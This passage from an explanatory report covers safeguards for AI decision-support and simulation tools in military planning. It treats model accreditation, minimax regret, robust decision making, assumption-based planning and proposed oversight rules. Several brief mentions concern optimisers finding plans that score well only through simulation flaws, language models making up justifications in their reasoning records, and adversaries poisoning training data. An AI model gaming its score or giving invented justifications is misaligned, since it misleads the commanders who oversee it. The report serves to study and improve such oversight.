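The statement of intended use must cover the type of problem, how the user will apply the model, and the kind of output. The Department of Defense also requires a record of the model's version, assumptions, limitations and risks, and of the sources and dates of its data. The Defense Intelligence Agency makes the final decision on whether a model represents foreign forces accurately.

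This process can catch wrong values, missing constraints and old data if the validators have something reliable to compare the model with. It can also warn users about conditions in which the model hasn't been tested. It is less likely to catch a misdirected plan, because the fault is in the score, not the simulation.

A simulation's accreditation can become misleading when its use changes. Suppose officials accredit a simulation for comparing three plans written by officers, and a developer then connects it to an optimiser that tests 10,000 plans. The program and data are the same, but the larger search is much more likely to find a plan that scores well only because of a flaw in the simulation. Under the instruction, the way a user applies a model is part of its intended use, so using the simulation with the optimiser should need its own accreditation.

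The Department of Defense manual *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (December 2024) sets stricter rules for simulations that replace live trials of weapons. Before reusing a validated model, testers must review whether the earlier validation applies to the new use. They may not validate a model with the data used to build, fit or train it. That rule would exclude the 84% score of the Dupuy Institute's combat model, because the battles used to test the model had also supplied its effectiveness values. Testers may be unable to accredit a model for conditions that lack live data.

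A simulation used only for planning falls under the general instruction, which lacks these detailed requirements. How far the instruction covers the planning software is also unclear. It defines a model as a representation of a system, entity, phenomenon or process, which clearly fits a combat simulation but less clearly fits a language model that writes plans.

Written rules requiring validation are weak evidence that models are validated well. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few tactical or operational models, other than physics-based ones, have ever been adequately validated. A direct test of the safeguard would compare plans made with accredited and unaccredited simulations in the same exercise, but there seems to be no published comparison.

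### Choosing a plan that holds up under several models

If several models remain plausible after validation, a staff can test its plans in all of them. Suppose the enemy's reserve stays where it is in one model, counterattacks in another, and blocks the main road in a third. The table shows each plan's score and, in brackets, its regret, which is the difference between that score and the best score any plan achieves in the same model.

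| Plan | Reserve stays | Reserve counterattacks | Reserve blocks the road | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast attack on one road | 90 (0) | 20 (50) | 50 (15) | 50 |
| Attack on two roads | 78 (12) | 60 (10) | 62 (3) | 12 |
| Slow advance with strong flank guards | 62 (28) | 70 (0) | 65 (0) | 28 |

The minimax regret rule picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest, here the attack on two roads. A more cautious rule compares only the worst scores and picks the slow advance, whose worst score is 62. But if the reserve stays, the slow advance scores 28 points less than the best plan, while the attack on two roads is never more than 12 points below the best plan.

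Those 12 points are also the cost of choosing the attack on two roads if the first model was right. Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how much the staff trusts that model. If p is the probability that the first model is right and the other two are equally likely, the average scores are

Fast attack: 90p + 35(1 − p)

Attack on two roads: 78p + 61(1 − p)

The fast attack is better on average only if p is above about 68%. A staff with strong evidence for the first model should therefore choose the fast attack, although minimax regret would reject it. The rule is most useful when the staff has no good basis for estimating p.

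Another weakness of minimax regret is that adding a plan nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose software proposes a fourth plan that scores 100 if the reserve counterattacks but only 10 in each of the other models. In the counterattack model, the regret of the attack on two roads then rises to 40 and that of the slow advance to 30. The slow advance becomes the recommended plan, even though neither plan has changed. If the 100 came from a simulation error, that error would have affected the decision even though the fourth plan was not chosen. Officers should therefore check any unusually high score before using it to calculate regret.

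RAND's robust decision making applies the same idea to many more possible futures. Analysts start with a few candidate plans and run each one hundreds or thousands of times, varying uncertain assumptions together. A computer program then searches the results for conditions that separate a plan's failures from its successes. The search might show that the fast attack usually fails when the reserve moves within six hours and fog grounds the drones. The staff can then revise the plan for that combination and test it again. The method doesn't require agreement on the probability of each future, but someone still has to decide which futures are plausible.

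This method can reveal plans that depend on a wrong value, an enemy that behaves conveniently or a narrow range of conditions. It could have caught the fixed two-hour resupply time if one of the models had included delays. It will not reveal an error that all the models share, and training an agent on several scenarios has the same limit.

The published military examples concern decisions about what to buy, and these allow more time than a battle does. RAND's *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* applied robust decision making to the mix of bombs and missiles that aircraft should carry in future wars. RAND called this work a proof-of-concept demonstration and concluded that the method could help planners. *Air Force Capability Development Planning* (Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues, 2019) estimates that a qualitative analysis of an Air Force investment problem takes 8 to 12 months,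 including data collection and discussion of the results. A headquarters with prepared models could run the tests faster, but would have less time to question the assumptions.

Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled (2019) modelled how a government divides its budget among defence measures when it knows little about the chance or outcome of a war. They found that making the budget robust to a wrong model means spending more on some measures and less on others. A plan that met a minimum standard under a wide range of errors was usually better than one that maximised the expected result. This finding comes from a mathematical model, so it supports the method but does not show that armies using it have done better.

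### Watching assumptions while troops carry out the plan

Even a plan that works in every model can fail if conditions change after the staff chooses it. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) sets out a method that RAND developed for the US Army. Planners first list the plan's important assumptions, then identify those that could fail during the period the plan covers. For each of these, they define signposts, which are events that show the assumption is failing or weakening. They also define shaping actions to influence whether the assumption holds and hedging actions to prepare for its failure.

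James Dewar's later book, *Assumption-Based Planning*, illustrates the difference between shaping and hedging actions with the example of going out to dinner. If the car is unreliable, repairing it beforehand is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action. The table applies the method to an imaginary attack through a minefield.

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
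|---|---|---|---|
| The minefield is no more than 120 metres deep | Engineers find mines beyond 120 metres | Attack before the enemy can extend it | Bring four extra line charges for each lane |
| The enemy's reserve stays in the east | Drones see its vehicles moving west | Stage a visible false attack in the east | Keep a company ready to block the road |
| Fuel arrives by noon | The convoy has not passed a checkpoint by ten | Send the convoy early and guard its route | Store a day's fuel near the front |

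This safeguard can catch out-of-date data, changes in enemy behaviour and conditions the software was not tested for. Unlike the other three, it can still help after the attack begins. But it works only if someone lists the right assumption and the warning comes early enough. If extra line charges take four hours to arrive, a signpost that appears one hour before the attack gives the commander a reason to stop, but the charges will arrive too late to clear a path through the minefield for the planned attack.

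Dewar and colleagues advise choosing signposts that are unambiguous and hard for an enemy to fake. Signposts can also give false alarms. If a staff watches 20 independent signposts, each with a 2% chance of a false alarm on any day, the chance of at least one that day is 33%. Stopping the operation every time will slow it down, but a staff that learns to ignore the alarms may miss a real one. Watching fewer assumptions, and choosing those most important to the plan, reduces the number of false alarms.

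Dewar reports that planners have used the method in all four main branches of the US military and in at least two foreign forces. In 1987, planners used it to find that a proposed military doctrine relied on the United States keeping its lead in advanced long-range weapons, and they changed the doctrine to address that assumption. In late 2000, a manufacturing company used the method and found that it had assumed the economy would keep growing, but the market fell before the company had finished preparing for a downturn.

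These cases show that the method can find assumptions that planners had overlooked, but not how often it prevents a failure. Dewar, who describes the cases, helped develop the method, and he acknowledges that prevented surprises are difficult to count. In an earlier report, he and his colleagues also conceded that following a single plan over time cannot prove the method's value without a competing plan for comparison. They instead judged the method by whether planners found it useful, which is a much easier standard to meet.

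RAND developed the method mainly for medium- and long-term defence planning, according to its *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*. An army could adapt it to an operation lasting hours or days, and software could monitor for the signposts. But evidence from long-range planning would not show whether a tired staff could define good signposts in time or act on them during a battle.

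### Recommendations for commanders and buyers

In 2025, CSET proposed three sets of questions for judging a decision-support system. They cover scope (whether users understand what the system should and should not do), data (whether its training data supports its conclusions), and human interaction (what the people and the software can do together in a particular setting). One tool in DASH-2 would fail the data test because it recommended an infrared-guided weapon without having weather data.

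CSET recommends that commanders set conditions for a system's use, train and qualify its operators, and certify units regularly. It also recommends that each unit appoint a Responsible AI Officer and record errors and harm. Probasco and colleagues add that commanders should be able to reverse a decision to use the software if conditions change. Regular certification could catch distribution shift that a single approval would miss, and incident records could give outsiders the error rates they currently lack.

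Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, are more concerned with gaps in the rules. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, argue that such software can shape a decision before a person becomes involved, and that its output is hard to verify under time pressure. They make four proposals:

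- The Pentagon should extend the directive to these systems, name a person accountable for each engagement, require human review at every stage of targeting and keep records of the software's reasoning.
- It should pay for more research and testing, including tests in realistic simulated conditions and protection against enemies who tamper with training data or feed the software false inputs.
- It should buy only systems that meet standards for reliability and for how well people can monitor them.
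- It should train operators, commanders and technical staff to recognise the ways these systems fail.

Reviewing every target at every stage would require more staff, but perhaps not an impossible number. If a force strikes 1,000 targets in a day and each needs four five-minute reviews, the reviews take about 333 staff-hours, or 28 people working 12-hour shifts. That is more than the 20 people on the Army's Maven targeting team but far fewer than the 2,000 who did such work in 2003. Whether five minutes is enough depends on how easily reviewers can get recent images and other independent evidence.

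Records of the software's reasoning could help investigators, but they are not proof, since language models can make up justifications. Training also has limits. Kahn and colleagues point out that if a headquarters orders its staff to trust software more than its accuracy justifies, the procedure is at fault, not the operators' judgement.

CSET and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy make a reasonable case for these measures, but neither supports it with a trial comparing units that follow the recommendations with units that don't. The organisers of an exercise could run such a trial by giving similar staffs the same software, planting known errors in its plans, and assigning a qualified operator or an AI officer to only some of the staffs. They could then count the errors each staff caught and measure how long it took.

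### The cost of delay

Every safeguard takes time, and soldiers may die while a staff checks a plan. Probasco and colleagues cite a rule made famous by the American general Colin Powell, that a commander needs at least 40% of the information about a situation but risks acting too late by waiting for more than 70%. The percentages can't be measured in practice, because nobody knows the total amount of information, but the rule is still a useful reminder that choosing to wait for certainty has consequences.

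Suppose 20% of draft plans are flawed and each flawed plan causes 50 extra casualties. An hour of review that halves the share of flawed plans to 10% prevents five casualties on average. If the troops waiting for the plan suffer three casualties an hour, that review is worthwhile. A second hour that halves the share again prevents only 2.5 more casualties, so the commander should act after the first. At eight casualties an hour, even the first hour of review causes more casualties than it prevents.

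No single review time therefore suits every decision. A staff preparing strikes weeks before a war has time to recheck each building, but a crew facing an incoming missile does not. For urgent decisions, much of the checking has to happen beforehand, for example by validating the simulation, preparing alternative plans and agreeing when the software must not be used.

Rejecting the software is not always safer either. In DASH-3, more than half of the human operators' plans failed a review on paper. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. A rule that always gave human judgement priority would not have prevented this mistake, though a second, independent check of the aircraft's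 identity might have, if the crew had had time for one.
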